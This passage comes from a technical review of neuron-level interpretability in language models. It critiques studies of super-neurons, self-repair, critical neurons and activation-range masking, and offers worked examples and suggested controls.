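The text describes the effect of amplifying super-neurons as often "exponentially greater", but it doesn't report a fitted curve, so this probably just means "much greater". It gives no effect sizes for any group, and the results appear only in plots, with one box per group in the extended version. The boxes show which groups have larger typical shifts and how much the results vary within a group, but we can't use them to reliably calculate how many times larger the shift is for one group than another, such as for neurons with 50 clusters compared with those with two.

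The spread within a group may also be misleading, depending on what was counted as one observation. Few neurons have more than 500 clusters. If a group contains five such neurons, each tested on 1,000 sentences, the 5,000 measurements can give a very precise average shift for those five but little evidence about what another super-neuron would do.

The neuron experiment is a small part of *Signal in the Noise*. The abstract lists neurons as one of four places to intervene, and Gong and colleagues' conference summary slide omits them. The paper's main claims concern directions shared by several neurons, so they don't depend on the neuron result.

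### More influence or more selectivity

A neuron's influence is how much the output changes when we scale the neuron. Its selectivity is how much more the output moves toward the connected clusters than toward other clusters. The claim that outputs move toward the connected clusters is about selectivity, but the reported findings are about influence.

Consider two neurons with these invented results for amplification:

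| Neuron | Shift toward connected clusters | Shift toward unconnected clusters |
|---|---|---|
| P, with 50 clusters | +30% | +29% |
| M, with one cluster | +5% | 0% |

M is better evidence than P that outputs follow the clusters, although P's effect looks stronger in the first column. The second column shows that P moves the predictions toward nearly everything the measure can detect, perhaps by making the model more confident, while M has a small effect that is specific to its cluster.

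For the neuron experiment, Gong and colleagues report only the first column and don't compare movement toward connected clusters with movement toward unconnected ones. Their result supports the claim that highly connected neurons have more influence on the predictions of these two small models, but it doesn't show whether the connections predict the direction of that influence.

The paper does include a comparison of this kind for feature directions. Some features are unrelated in meaning to a target feature but overlap with it in direction. Adding the direction of such a feature moved the predictions toward the target's tokens more than adding a random direction did, and more so when the overlap was larger. A similar test for neurons would pair each connected cluster with an unconnected one. The two clusters should have the same number of tokens, with similar frequencies, and the model's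 predictions should be about equally close to both before the intervention. The starting closeness matters because Δc divides by it. An increase of 0.05 is a relative change of 50% from 0.1, but only 10% from 0.5.

There is some reason to expect such a comparison to favor the connected clusters. If the neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, as seems likely, then changing one by δ changes the stream's inner product with a feature's direction by δ times the connection strength. This change is more than 0.2δ in absolute terms for a strongly connected feature, and about 0.044δ for a typical unconnected feature in Pythia-70M if that feature's direction is unrelated to the coordinates. The connected features should thus respond at least four or five times as strongly. But this only describes the stream right after the intervention. Later layers may process the two features differently,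 and a change in a feature may have little effect on the tokens in its set.

The direction of the shift also depends on the coordinate's sign. Amplifying a positive coordinate moves the stream toward the features that have positive weights on it, while amplifying a negative one moves the stream away from them. If the sign varies between sentences, averaging the shifts partly cancels the two effects. Averaging their absolute sizes avoids the cancellation but doesn't show whether the output moved toward the clusters or away from them. A study could keep the direction by analysing positive and negative values separately, or by adding a fixed positive amount to the coordinate instead of multiplying it.

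Another problem is that each test sentence is written to make its target token a natural continuation, so the predictions are often close to the relevant token set even before the neuron is changed. Any disturbance that makes the model less capable will then tend to move the predictions away from the set. If masking a neuron connected to dice lowers the probability of "dice" after "The gambler picked up the", the neuron may have contributed to that prediction, or the model may have become worse at completing sentences in general. One could distinguish these explanations by masking the same neuron on sentences about law and checking whether the probabilities of "court" and "judge" fall as much.

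### Combining the clusters of one neuron

When a neuron has one connected cluster, the choice of token set is clear. A super-neuron has more than 500 clusters, and the first version of the paper doesn't specify how it combines the shifts toward them. The method of combining them can produce or hide a relation between the number of clusters and the size of the shift.

If we took the largest shift among each neuron's clusters, neurons with more clusters would seem to move the output further even if their connections meant nothing. When every shift is independent random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the largest of two averages 0.56 and the largest of 500 averages about 3. The real bias would be smaller, since shifts toward similar clusters tend to be correlated, but it would favour the pattern that Gong and colleagues found. Measuring every neuron against the same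 number of randomly chosen clusters would remove the bias.

Merging all the clusters into one large token set has the opposite problem. Suppose the set in the four-word example also included "sonnet", as if the neuron were connected to poetry too. The weighted cosine similarity would be 0.2 + 0.12 + 0.4 + 0.02 = 0.74 before the intervention and 0.1 + 0.42 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.63 after it, a 15% decrease instead of the 42% increase. If the set contains the tokens of 500 clusters, nearly every word has a close neighbour in it, so c is high whatever the model predicts.

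Averaging the shifts avoids both problems, but the average has an upper limit, at least for the weighted overlap. Probabilities add up to 1, so if 500 clusters have token sets with no tokens in common, their average overlap with the predictions can't exceed 1/500. A super-neuron therefore can't make all of its functions dominate the output at once. If amplification produces a large shift, some clusters probably gain overlap while others lose it, and the average doesn't show which.

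Selecting the scale factor can also bias the result. In the experiment with feature directions, Gong and colleagues tried many scales for each sentence and kept the one with the greatest improvement. The random directions went through the same selection, so the comparison is still fair. For neurons, the same selection would give a positive or zero shift even for a neuron that usually moves the output away from its clusters, because the range from 0 to 20 includes s = 1, which changes nothing. Reporting the shift at each scale factor separately would avoid this.

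### Size and frequency

Even the link between connections and influence may have a simpler explanation. Neurons with more connections may just have larger output weights or activations, so that scaling them by the same factor changes the residual stream more.

Both can vary among the hidden units of a feed-forward block, but coordinates of the residual stream can differ only in the size of their values. At s = 20, a coordinate with a typical value of 10 moves by 190, and one with a typical value of 0.5 moves by 9.5. Coordinates with large values might also have more strong connections, because an SAE has to reconstruct them accurately. If they do, size alone would produce a relation between connections and influence.

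This explanation doesn't fit all the findings. Masking a coordinate with a value of 10 also moves it 20 times as far as masking one with a value of 0.5. If super-neurons differed from other neurons only in having larger values, masking them should have an unusually large effect too, but Gong and colleagues found an unusually small one. The size of the values may still explain much of the difference among the other groups, where masking and amplification both have more effect on neurons with more clusters.

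How often a unit is active matters mostly for hidden units, which can be inactive. Suppose two units each shift the output by 20% when active, and one is active on 90% of the test sentences and the other on 10%. Their average shifts are 18% and 2%. A unit with many functions has more occasions to be active, so it will often have the larger average effect even if each of its functions is no stronger than that of a specialised unit. This could be counted as part of a polysemantic unit's influence, but it doesn't mean that scaling the unit has more effect on a given sentence. A study can test that separately by including only sentences on which both units are active.

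A neuron's layer could also explain the effect. Gong and colleagues pool neurons from different layers and from different parts of each layer, and a change in a late layer passes through fewer layers that could weaken or amplify it before the output. If highly connected neurons are concentrated in certain layers, those layers may cause the effect. For feature directions, the extended version includes regressions that control for the type of layer. For the neuron experiment, Gong and colleagues report no control for output-weight size or activation frequency.

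The most convincing design would compare two neurons from the same layer, one connected to dice but not law and the other to law but not dice, with scale factors chosen so that both change the residual stream by the same amount. If outputs move toward the connected clusters, then on the same sentences the first neuron should shift predictions more toward dice than the second does, and the second should shift them more toward law. A difference in general influence couldn't explain this result, because it could only raise or lower a neuron's effects on both topics together.

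### Clusters of continuations

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, start from a model's outputs rather than from a neuron's connections. They sample many continuations of one prompt, sort them into clusters, and test whether scaling the internal features behind a cluster makes its continuations more likely. They scale sparse features, not neurons, so their results don't show how any single neuron behaves, but their experiment includes comparisons that the neuron experiment lacks.

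The main tests use Qwen3-8B and 300 ambiguous questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Cho and colleagues sampled 500 different answers to each question and represented each answer by two vectors. The first comes from a text-embedding model and captures the answer's meaning. The second describes the features that produced the answer, which come from transcoders. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, as a sum of a few features.

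For a feature j with activation hⱼ in the prompt, the contribution to a token of the answer is

Aⱼ = hⱼ · ∂(ℓ − ℓ̄)/∂hⱼ

where ℓ is the token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities, and ℓ̄ is the average score over the whole vocabulary. This is the same product of activation and gradient that Dreyer and colleagues used to trace a vision neuron's inputs to lower units. Averaging it over the tokens of the answer gives one entry of the second vector.

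The clustering minimises

H + β·(γ·Dₑ + (1 − γ)·Dₐ)

Dₑ is the average squared distance between the answers' meaning vectors and the centre of their cluster, and Dₐ is the average absolute difference between their contribution vectors and that cluster's centre. H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which grows as the answers spread over more clusters. A larger β produces more clusters. γ sets the weight of meaning relative to mechanism.

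The clusters needn't correspond to topics. When asked who sang a certain song, the model invented many different artists. With β = 0.5, the method found three clusters that differed in style: a solo artist with the title in special formatting, a band with further details about it, and an answer with little formatting. Each contained a wide range of artists. At β = 0.75, the cluster about bands split into answers listing a supergroup's members and answers describing a band by its genre. For a neuron that controls formatting, such clusters would be more useful than token sets.

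Cho and colleagues compare their method with K-means on either vector alone and report that theirs has the lowest combined error in 94% of settings. The comparison seems to be tilted in their method's favour. In one setting, their method puts almost all answers in a single cluster, with an average Dₐ of 18.85, while K-means on the contribution vectors produces several clusters with a Dₐ of 45.08. Splitting a group can't increase the distance to the best possible centres, so the two methods must use different centres. Their method uses medians, which minimise absolute differences, while K-means normally uses averages. The scaling experiment is better evidence that the clusters reflect something real in the model.

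### From removal to doubling

For each cluster, Cho and colleagues choose the medoid, the actual answer closest to the centre. They take the 5 or 10 features with the largest contributions to it, positive or negative, and multiply each feature's activation in the prompt by

s = 1 + ε · (sign of the feature's contribution)

with ε between −1 and 1. At ε = 1, features that support the answer double and features that oppose it disappear. At ε = −1, the reverse happens. Positive values of ε should therefore always favour the cluster. The change applies only at the layers and prompt tokens where the features were active, so any effect on the answer has to come from the model's processing of the prompt.

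The outcome is a cluster-centred score. For cluster k, it is

L_k = sum over the answers in k of the average of (ℓ − ℓ̄) over the answer's tokens

and the result of an intervention is the difference between L_k with and without scaling. To limit the cost, Cho and colleagues used ten answers per cluster and only clusterings with 2 to 10 clusters.

They ran the same test with two baselines. One uses clusters based on meaning alone, with the same number of clusters, and takes the features from their medoids. The other keeps the original clusters but takes the features from a randomly chosen answer in the cluster. The tests cover nine combinations of β and γ. Averaging the reported results over all nine gives these changes in the score:

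| Source of the features | ε = −1 | ε = −0.5 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medoid of the joint cluster | −1.68 | −0.63 | +0.36 | +0.48 |
| Random answer in the joint cluster | −1.15 | −0.42 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Medoid of the meaning-only cluster | −0.42 | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.62 |

With features from the joint clusters' medoids, the score rises and falls with ε as predicted. The correlation between ε and the change in score ranges from 0.21 to 0.39, depending on β and γ, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 for random answers and close to zero for clusters based on meaning alone. Even the highest correlation is modest, so ε predicts the response of an individual cluster poorly.

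The bottom row shows what an unselective intervention looks like. Pushing in either direction lowers the score. We can separate this from the selective effect by splitting the results for ε = 1 and ε = −1 into two parts. Half of their sum is what the two interventions have in common, and half of their difference is what reverses with the direction:

| Source of the features | Common part | Reversing part |
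|---|---|---|
| Medoid of the joint cluster | −0.60 | 1.08 |
| Random answer in the joint cluster | −0.50 | 0.65 |
| Medoid of the meaning-only cluster | −0.52 | −0.10 |

The common part is almost the same for all three. Scaling a handful of influential features apparently costs the target answers about half a point whichever features one chooses, and only the reversing part depends on whether the features belong to the cluster. A study that tried only removal would record a loss in all three cases and might attribute every one of them to the cluster's features. (The common part need not be damage in each case, since a response that levels off at high ε would also contribute to it.)

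Results vary a good deal between individual examples. For a question about a television show, one cluster contains answers saying that the show is not officially recognised. Doubling the features of the cluster's medoid raised the average score of the other answers in the cluster by 0.239, and removing them lowered it by 0.228. Removing the features of another answer in the cluster, which begins "not a well-known or", instead raised the average score by 0.258, and doubling them barely changed it (−0.011). Two answers with nearly the same meaning can therefore lead to quite different predictions about which features matter.

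The advantage of the joint clusters comes partly from how they are formed, though. The contribution Aⱼ is a linear estimate of how much the centred score would rise if feature j doubled. By grouping answers with similar contributions, Cho and colleagues group answers whose scores should respond similarly to scaling. The experiment measures the same score under the same kind of scaling. It confirms that the linear estimates remain useful from removal to doubling, and that they carry over from one answer to its neighbours. It is less informative about whether the clusters would predict an effect that wasn't used to form them. Gong and colleagues, by contrast, use decoder directions to connect neurons to feature clusters, without measuring any effect on the output. If scaling a neuron moved the output selectively toward its connected clusters, that would be more surprising and therefore stronger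 evidence.

### Comparing clusters with one another

Subtracting the vocabulary average from a token's score removes changes that affect all tokens equally, which have no effect on the probabilities. It doesn't compare the target cluster with the other clusters. Suppose an intervention raises the score of "dice" from 10 to 11 and that of "sonnet" from 10 to 13, in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens whose other scores stay the same. The average rises by only 0.00004, so the centred score of "dice" rises by almost exactly 1. The intervention therefore appears to favour "dice", even though the probability of "dice" falls from 50% to 12% if the two words have practically all the probability between them.

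The difference between two scores has a direct interpretation, because for two tokens that could come next in the same text

ℓ(A) − ℓ(B) = log(p(A) / p(B))

In the example, the difference between "dice" and "sonnet" goes from 0 to −2, which correctly shows that the model now prefers "sonnet". Longer answers diverge after the first differing token, so one should compare the log probabilities of whole answers.

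To apply this to clusters, a researcher can scale the features of each cluster in turn and record the effect on every cluster. If scaling the features for dice changes the scores of dice, poetry and law by +0.6, +0.5 and +0.5, the intervention is barely specific to dice. If the changes are +0.6, 0 and −0.1, it is selective. The centred score for dice is +0.6 in both cases. In their main results, Cho and colleagues report the change for the target cluster only, which isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. The baselines show that not every set of features raises its target, but they don't show what happens to the competing answers.

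This comparison is also harder to pass by accident. One cluster's score can change a lot because the model is more confident, the intervention is larger, or the neuron is generally influential. None of these is a reason to expect that the cluster connected to whatever was scaled will gain the most, consistently across clusters.

For a polysemantic neuron, the comparison should include a cluster that the neuron is not connected to. If a neuron serves both dice and poetry, amplifying it may raise both equally, and someone who compared only these two would conclude that the neuron has no selective effect. If dice and poetry rise equally but an unconnected cluster such as law does not, the output follows both connected clusters. If amplifying the neuron on sentences about dice raises only dice, the output follows only the function already in use.

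## Why amplification and suppression have unequal effects

Gong and colleagues found that masking a super-neuron barely changes the output, while amplifying it changes the output a great deal. Simple arithmetic should produce some imbalance of this kind for any neuron. But arithmetic alone can't explain why super-neurons had less effect than neurons with few clusters when masked, and more effect when amplified.

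### The range of scale factors

Scaling a neuron by s adds (s − 1)·a·v to the residual stream. At s = 0 this removes the neuron's usual contribution, and at s = 20 it adds nineteen times that contribution. Even if the output responded in exact proportion, this amplification would have nineteen times the effect of masking.

Converting scores to probabilities changes this ratio. Suppose the neuron contributes 0.2 to the score of "dice" and nothing to any other token. Masking lowers the score by 0.2 and s = 20 raises it by 3.8, with these results:

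| Probability of "dice" at s = 1 | At s = 0 | At s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | 83.2% |
| 90% | 88.1% | 99.8% |

If "dice" starts at 10%, amplification changes its probability about 44 times as much as masking does. If it starts at 90%, amplification changes it only 5 times as much, because the probability can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

A fair comparison changes s by the same amount in each direction from its normal value of 1, for example to s = 0 and s = 2, and measures the change in scores. Matching s = 20 in the other direction would require s = −18, which isn't suppression because the neuron would push the opposite way with eighteen times its usual strength.

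*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studies how the language model Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant and the characters it plays. It pushes each SAE feature equally in both directions, by adding the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at every token, multiplied by plus or minus twice the feature's highest recorded activation. The negative push differs from removing the feature, which would change nothing on a text where the feature is inactive. The push subtracts twice the feature's peak activation even there. The paper uses these pushes to label what each feature does and doesn't compare the sizes of the two effects.

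The range argument applies equally to every neuron. If each neuron's effect is c·|s − 1|, where c is a constant for that neuron, then a neuron with a smaller effect than another at s = 0 also has a smaller effect at s = 20. A linear response therefore cannot explain the change in rank that Gong and colleagues report. Something must either protect the output when a super-neuron is masked or magnify the effect when the neuron is amplified.

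### Other units that carry the same feature

Masking a neuron may do little because other neurons carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) tested this in a 125-million-parameter language model with a modified feed-forward block. Each block uses a quarter of its parameters for units that combine two numbers A and B, both between 0 and 1, into A·B ("A and B") or A·(1 − B) ("A and not B"). One unit in the first layer separates very frequent tokens, such as "the" and commas, from content words.

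Ablating this unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token, so 0.001 nats is a change of about 0.1% in a typical p. Oskin then removed the direction for the same distinction from the layer's entire output, and so from every unit that carries it. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. The same test for a unit that tracks sentence boundaries gave a ratio of 228.

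The random direction is a weak control. A layer's output may vary a lot along a direction that the model uses and hardly at all along a random one, so removing the random direction takes away less activation. A fairer control would remove the same amount. Oskin also reports the damage from removing a direction only as a ratio, which makes it hard to compare with the 0.001 nats for a single unit.

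Oskin ablated all the logical units in each of twelve layers, one layer at a time, and the increases in loss added up to about 3.5 nats. Ablating them in all layers at once increased the loss by 5.16 nats. The difference suggests that layers can partly compensate for one another. This result comes from one small model with an unusual architecture, so the amount of redundancy in GPT-2 or Pythia could be quite different.

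Redundancy explains why masking one neuron has a small effect relative to the whole, but it doesn't by itself make amplification and suppression unequal. If ten neurons each contribute 1 to a total of 10 for dice, masking one leaves 9 and multiplying one by 20 gives 29. These changes of −1 and +19 would be the same without the other nine neurons. The imbalance grows beyond this only if the later layers respond nonlinearly. For example, they may treat any total between 5 and 15 as "dice is present" and react differently above 15, in which case masking one neuron has no effect but amplifying one does.

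If nothing else contributes to a coordinate, masking it removes only 4% of the readout of a feature with a connection strength of 0.2, as calculated earlier. Multiplying the coordinate by s = 20 adds 76%. But this difference is the same for any neuron with a connection of that strength. It could explain the change of rank only if the features connected to super-neurons depend less on them than other features depend on their own neurons. Gong and colleagues don't report whether they do.

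### Self-repair in later layers

With redundancy, other units already carry the feature before the intervention and continue to do so afterwards. In self-repair, later components change their behaviour because an earlier one is missing. Wang and colleagues (2022) reported self-repair in GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, also found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

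They distinguish two effects of an ablation. The direct effect is the change in the answer's score if all later layers keep their original outputs. The total effect also includes the changes in those layers. One would expect the total effect to be larger, because damage should spread. In most layers it was smaller. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues:

1. recorded how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the most likely token;
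2. replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt, repeating this with 15 different prompts;
3. measured the direct contributions of the later layers again.

When researchers ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this after the Hydra, which grows new heads when it loses one. They also found that late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted this token was ablated. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost score.

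The two mechanisms affect amplification differently. A backup layer that acts only when something is missing weakens suppression but not amplification, which produces the imbalance. A block that subtracts a fixed share of whatever it receives weakens both by the same proportion. If it subtracts 70%, masking changes the score by −0.3 instead of −1, and s = 20 changes it by +5.7 instead of +19, so the effect of amplification is still 19 times as large.

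Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, have since found a form of the second mechanism in models processing ordinary text, without any ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the one the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2.

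To test whether the next layer responds to the previous one, researchers multiplied the previous layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer read it. At 2, the next layer's output opposed the original contribution more strongly. At 0, the cosine similarity between the two became positive in some layers, mostly early ones, so the next layer was adding back some of what had been removed. The response was close to linear over this range. Cosine similarity measures only direction, so these results don't show how much of a change the next layer cancels.

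When a small change Δ to the residual stream lies in some directions, the next layer adds λΔ, making the total change (1 + λ)Δ. Patrawala and colleagues computed λ for the fifty directions in which the previous layer wrote most. The values clustered around −1, where the next layer cancels the change completely, and around 0.5, where it strengthens the change by half. Two neurons in the same layer could therefore have equally long output weights but very different effects, depending on the directions of those weights.

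This correction would weaken suppression and amplification by the same proportion if it stayed linear, but it begins to fail once the previous layer's contribution is more than doubled. Suppose a layer cancels 70% of any change up to one unit and can't cancel more than 0.7. Masking then has a net effect of −0.3, while amplifying with s = 20 has a net effect of 19 − 0.7 = 18.3, which is 61 times as large. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering a model often takes extreme values, up to ten times a feature's highest natural activation.

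They did not find the correction in GPT-2, one of the two models in which Gong and colleagues tested super-neurons, and they did not test Pythia. Backup behaviour is a better candidate explanation in GPT-2, since Wang and colleagues found it in GPT-2 small. But McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, and removing a single coordinate may be too small a change to trigger a backup.

One could check this by masking a super-neuron while holding all later layers at their original outputs. If masking now has a large effect on the model's output, the later layers had been compensating for it. If the effect is still small, the neuron contributed little or its features were mostly represented elsewhere.

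### Activations outside the usual range

Amplification may also have a large effect because it disrupts the later layers. No text drives a neuron to twenty times its natural activation, so training never shaped how those layers respond to such a value. The output can then change a lot without reflecting any of the neuron's functions.

Normalisation is one way this could happen, since a very large coordinate shrinks all the others. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10. After rescaling, scaling the coordinate multiplies the rest by these factors:

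| Coordinate's natural value | At s = 0 | At s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.001 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.05 |

For the coordinate with a value of 10, masking is a mild disturbance, but amplifying it with s = 20 shrinks the rest of the stream to 7% of its usual size at the next layer's input. For the coordinate with a value of 1,000, masking is more disruptive than amplification. The later layers have always received the rest of the stream with that large value present, and without it they receive everything else at a hundred times its usual size. Whether suppression or amplification takes a model further from its normal states therefore depends on the neuron, since zero is a normal value for a ReLU neuron that is usually inactive but a highly abnormal one for a coordinate that is always near 1,000.

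### Critical neurons in 70B models

For some neurons, suppression is far more harmful than amplification. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal disables a model. They added random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text, repeated this 100 times, and ranked all neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then masked neurons one by one from the top of the list, keeping the earlier ones masked, until the perplexity on the text had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model that always gave equal probability to ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10.

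Breaking a model by masking neurons took between 3 and 45 neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B required seven. With these masked, it answered every question with a string of backslashes and scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried.

They also multiplied the activations of the critical neurons by other factors and measured perplexity on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text:

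| Scale factor | Llama 3.3 70B (7 neurons) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (3 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 189 | 401 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 1 | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Masking raised perplexity more than any other factor in both models. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of about 128,000. The masked model's perplexity is much higher, at 3.85 million, because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

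These figures rule out the range argument for these neurons. A factor of −5 moves the stream six times as far as masking does, and −1 moves it twice as far, yet both do much less harm than masking. In Llama, the size of the activation seems to matter more than its sign, as we would expect if the neurons mainly kept normalisation at its usual level. The sign matters more in the DeepSeek model, where a factor of 5 is nearly harmless but −1 is not.

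Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because the damage is too abrupt. As the multiplier on the activation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, Llama's perplexity rises from about 6 to more than 2,000, although normalisation would enlarge the rest of the stream by a factor of at most 1.7. Some later component may work properly only if the activation exceeds a threshold. Qin and colleagues suggest a link to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever they mean, but they don't test it.

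The comparison between scale factors is also tilted toward masking. Qin and colleagues chose each set because masking it raised perplexity at least tenfold, then tested which scale factor did the most damage when applied to that set. A fairer comparison would require a second search that multiplies neurons by 5 until perplexity has risen tenfold, so that the two sets could be compared. The bias is unlikely to explain the gap between 1,296 and 3.85 million, but it could easily hide other neurons that are harmless to mask and harmful to amplify.

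### Reconciling the two studies

The results look contradictory, but the experiments differ in several ways that matter. Gong and colleagues scaled super-neurons individually, as far as their description shows, whereas Qin and colleagues masked whole sets. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has four critical neurons, Qin and colleagues masked every combination:

| Neurons masked | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|
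| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.7 |
| Any three | 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

Masking all four neurons together raises the loss about 126 times as much as the four single maskings combined. Someone who masked them only one at a time would conclude that they hardly matter. Super-neurons could likewise be harmless to mask individually because the others remain. Masking all the super-neurons in a layer at once would test for this strong form of redundancy.

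The outcome measures differ too. Perplexity rises whenever the correct token becomes less likely, and it has no upper limit. Gong and colleagues measure how close the predictions are to a feature's token set, and this measure has limited room to fall. In the earlier four-word example, the weighted cosine similarity started at 0.38. It could fall by at most 74%, to 0.1, but could rise by 163%, to 1. If an amplified neuron made the model predict "dice" after every text, similarity to the dice cluster would be at its maximum, but perplexity would be very high. If the two studies had swapped measures, each could therefore have found the other's imbalance.

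The two studies also used different factors and models. Qin and colleagues used factors up to 5, and Gong and colleagues used factors up to 20. The smallest model in which Qin and colleagues found critical neurons has 500 million parameters, about seven times as many as Pythia-70M and four times as many as GPT-2 small.

### Outlier dimensions

Both studies may nevertheless concern the same kind of unit. Most of the critical neurons belong to the "down projection", the last step of a feed-forward block, which converts hidden activations back to the width of the residual stream. The natural reading is that a neuron here is one coordinate of the vector that the block adds to the stream, and super-neurons are probably coordinates too. (Qin and colleagues' own count of neurons doesn't settle this. It implies about 776 million for Qwen2.5-32B, more than 400 times the number of hidden units in that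 model's feed-forward blocks, and may count each unit once per token.)

Earlier researchers had found a few coordinates with extreme values. Qin and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who found very large activations that persist at fixed positions across layers, and Bondarenko and colleagues (2021), who connected activation outliers to how attention handles special tokens. They also cite Yu and colleagues (2025), who found single weights in the down projection whose removal severely damages a model.

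Qin and colleagues argue that their critical neurons are not outliers of this kind, because the collapse looks the same whether the computer stores numbers with 16, 32 or 64 bits. This rules out rounding errors and overflow, but a coordinate with a value of 1,000 is an outlier at any precision. They also report that masking changed the "RMSNorm values", which concern normalisation, by exactly zero in every layer. Since perplexity rose 100,000-fold, these values are probably something masking can't affect, such as the learned weights of the normalisation step. Their ranking also favours outliers, because it uses the absolute change in activation, and the same noise will usually change a coordinate with values in the hundreds more than it changes one with values near 1.

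If super-neurons are outlier coordinates, that could explain several of Gong and colleagues' findings. The size of these coordinates would account for their hundreds of connections. Amplifying one would leave the rest of the stream with little influence. Masking only one might have little effect if other outliers kept normalisation and attention working.

Nobody seems to have checked whether super-neurons and critical neurons overlap. Qin and colleagues mention the super-neuron result but don't look for super-neurons among their critical neurons. Flipping the sign of a super-neuron (s = −1) would be informative because it leaves the stream's length unchanged. If only the coordinate's size matters, the output should stay almost the same. If the model uses the coordinate as part of many features, the output should move away from the connected clusters, about twice as far as it does under masking.

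## Suppressing one function and sparing the others

Scaling a neuron by a fixed factor changes its contribution on every text where it is active. Weakening only its response to dice requires a rule that treats texts about dice and poetry differently. That rule might use the size of the activation. If the neuron's activation is usually near 2 on texts about dice and near 5 on texts about poetry, a program can remove activations near 2 and leave those near 5 unchanged.

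### Zeroing a range of activations

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activation over texts about a target concept. They set the activation to zero whenever it falls between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ. The activations for one concept are close to normally distributed, so this range covers about 98.8% of them.

The range also covers some activations that belong to other concepts. For two normal distributions with the same σ, the share depends on the distance between their means:

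| Distance between the means | Other concept's activations inside the range |
|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 98% |
| 1σ | 93% |
| 2σ | 69% |
| 3σ | 31% |
| 5σ | 0.6% |

The method therefore works only when the means are several standard deviations apart. When they are one standard deviation apart, it is nearly the same as masking the whole neuron.

Haider and colleagues tested it on models that had to assign texts to classes, such as the four news sections of the AG News dataset or the 14 article categories of DBpedia. Their neurons are coordinates of the residual stream near the end of the model. For each class, they took the coordinates with the largest average absolute activation (half of all coordinates in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B), then zeroed them either always or only inside the target's range. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first for the target class and then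 for the other classes:

| Model and dataset | Always zeroed | Zeroed inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 / 15.5 | 84.9 / 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 / 10.3 | 73.7 / 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 / 15.4 | 78.2 / 1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | 93.4 / 66.0 | 93.5 / 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 / 69.6 | 79.7 / 59.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia | 99.2 / 91.2 | 98.6 / 66.3 |

Using the ranges reduces the damage to other classes in every row and suppresses the target almost as well. It also does less harm to Llama's general abilities. Always zeroing the AG News coordinates raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 12.8, while using the ranges raised it to 8.0.

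But the method is selective only in GPT-2. In Llama, the other classes still lose 48 to 66 points. Even in GPT-2, most of the selectivity comes from the choice of coordinates. On AG News, zeroing them on every text produces a gap of 72 points between the target and the other classes, and using the ranges widens it to 79. By another measure, the ranges do worse on AG News. The average probability that GPT-2 gave to the correct label on the other classes fell by 0.22 with the ranges and by 0.16 without them.

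Another problem with interpreting these results is that the ranges catch nearly every selected coordinate on texts about the target, but fewer on other texts. On the target, the model therefore loses about as much as it does under full masking. If the target is sport, for example, the ranges in effect detect texts about sport and switch off a large part of the layer in response. This could destroy the model's accuracy on sport even if none of the coordinates had a function specific to sport.

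One could test this by asking the model a different question about the same texts, such as whether they are in the past tense. If range masking on sport texts also ruins these answers, it has disrupted the model wherever sport comes up instead of isolating one function. Haider and colleagues don't report such a test. The small rise in perplexity on Wikipedia offers some reassurance, but it is an average over text on every topic, so damage limited to sport texts might barely affect it.

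### A score for separability

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure how far apart a neuron's activations are for different concepts. Let f₁ to f_k be the distributions of its activation on texts about each of k concepts, and let M be the average of these distributions. With H for entropy in bits, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

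JSD = H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(f_k)) / k

and the neuron's separability is

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

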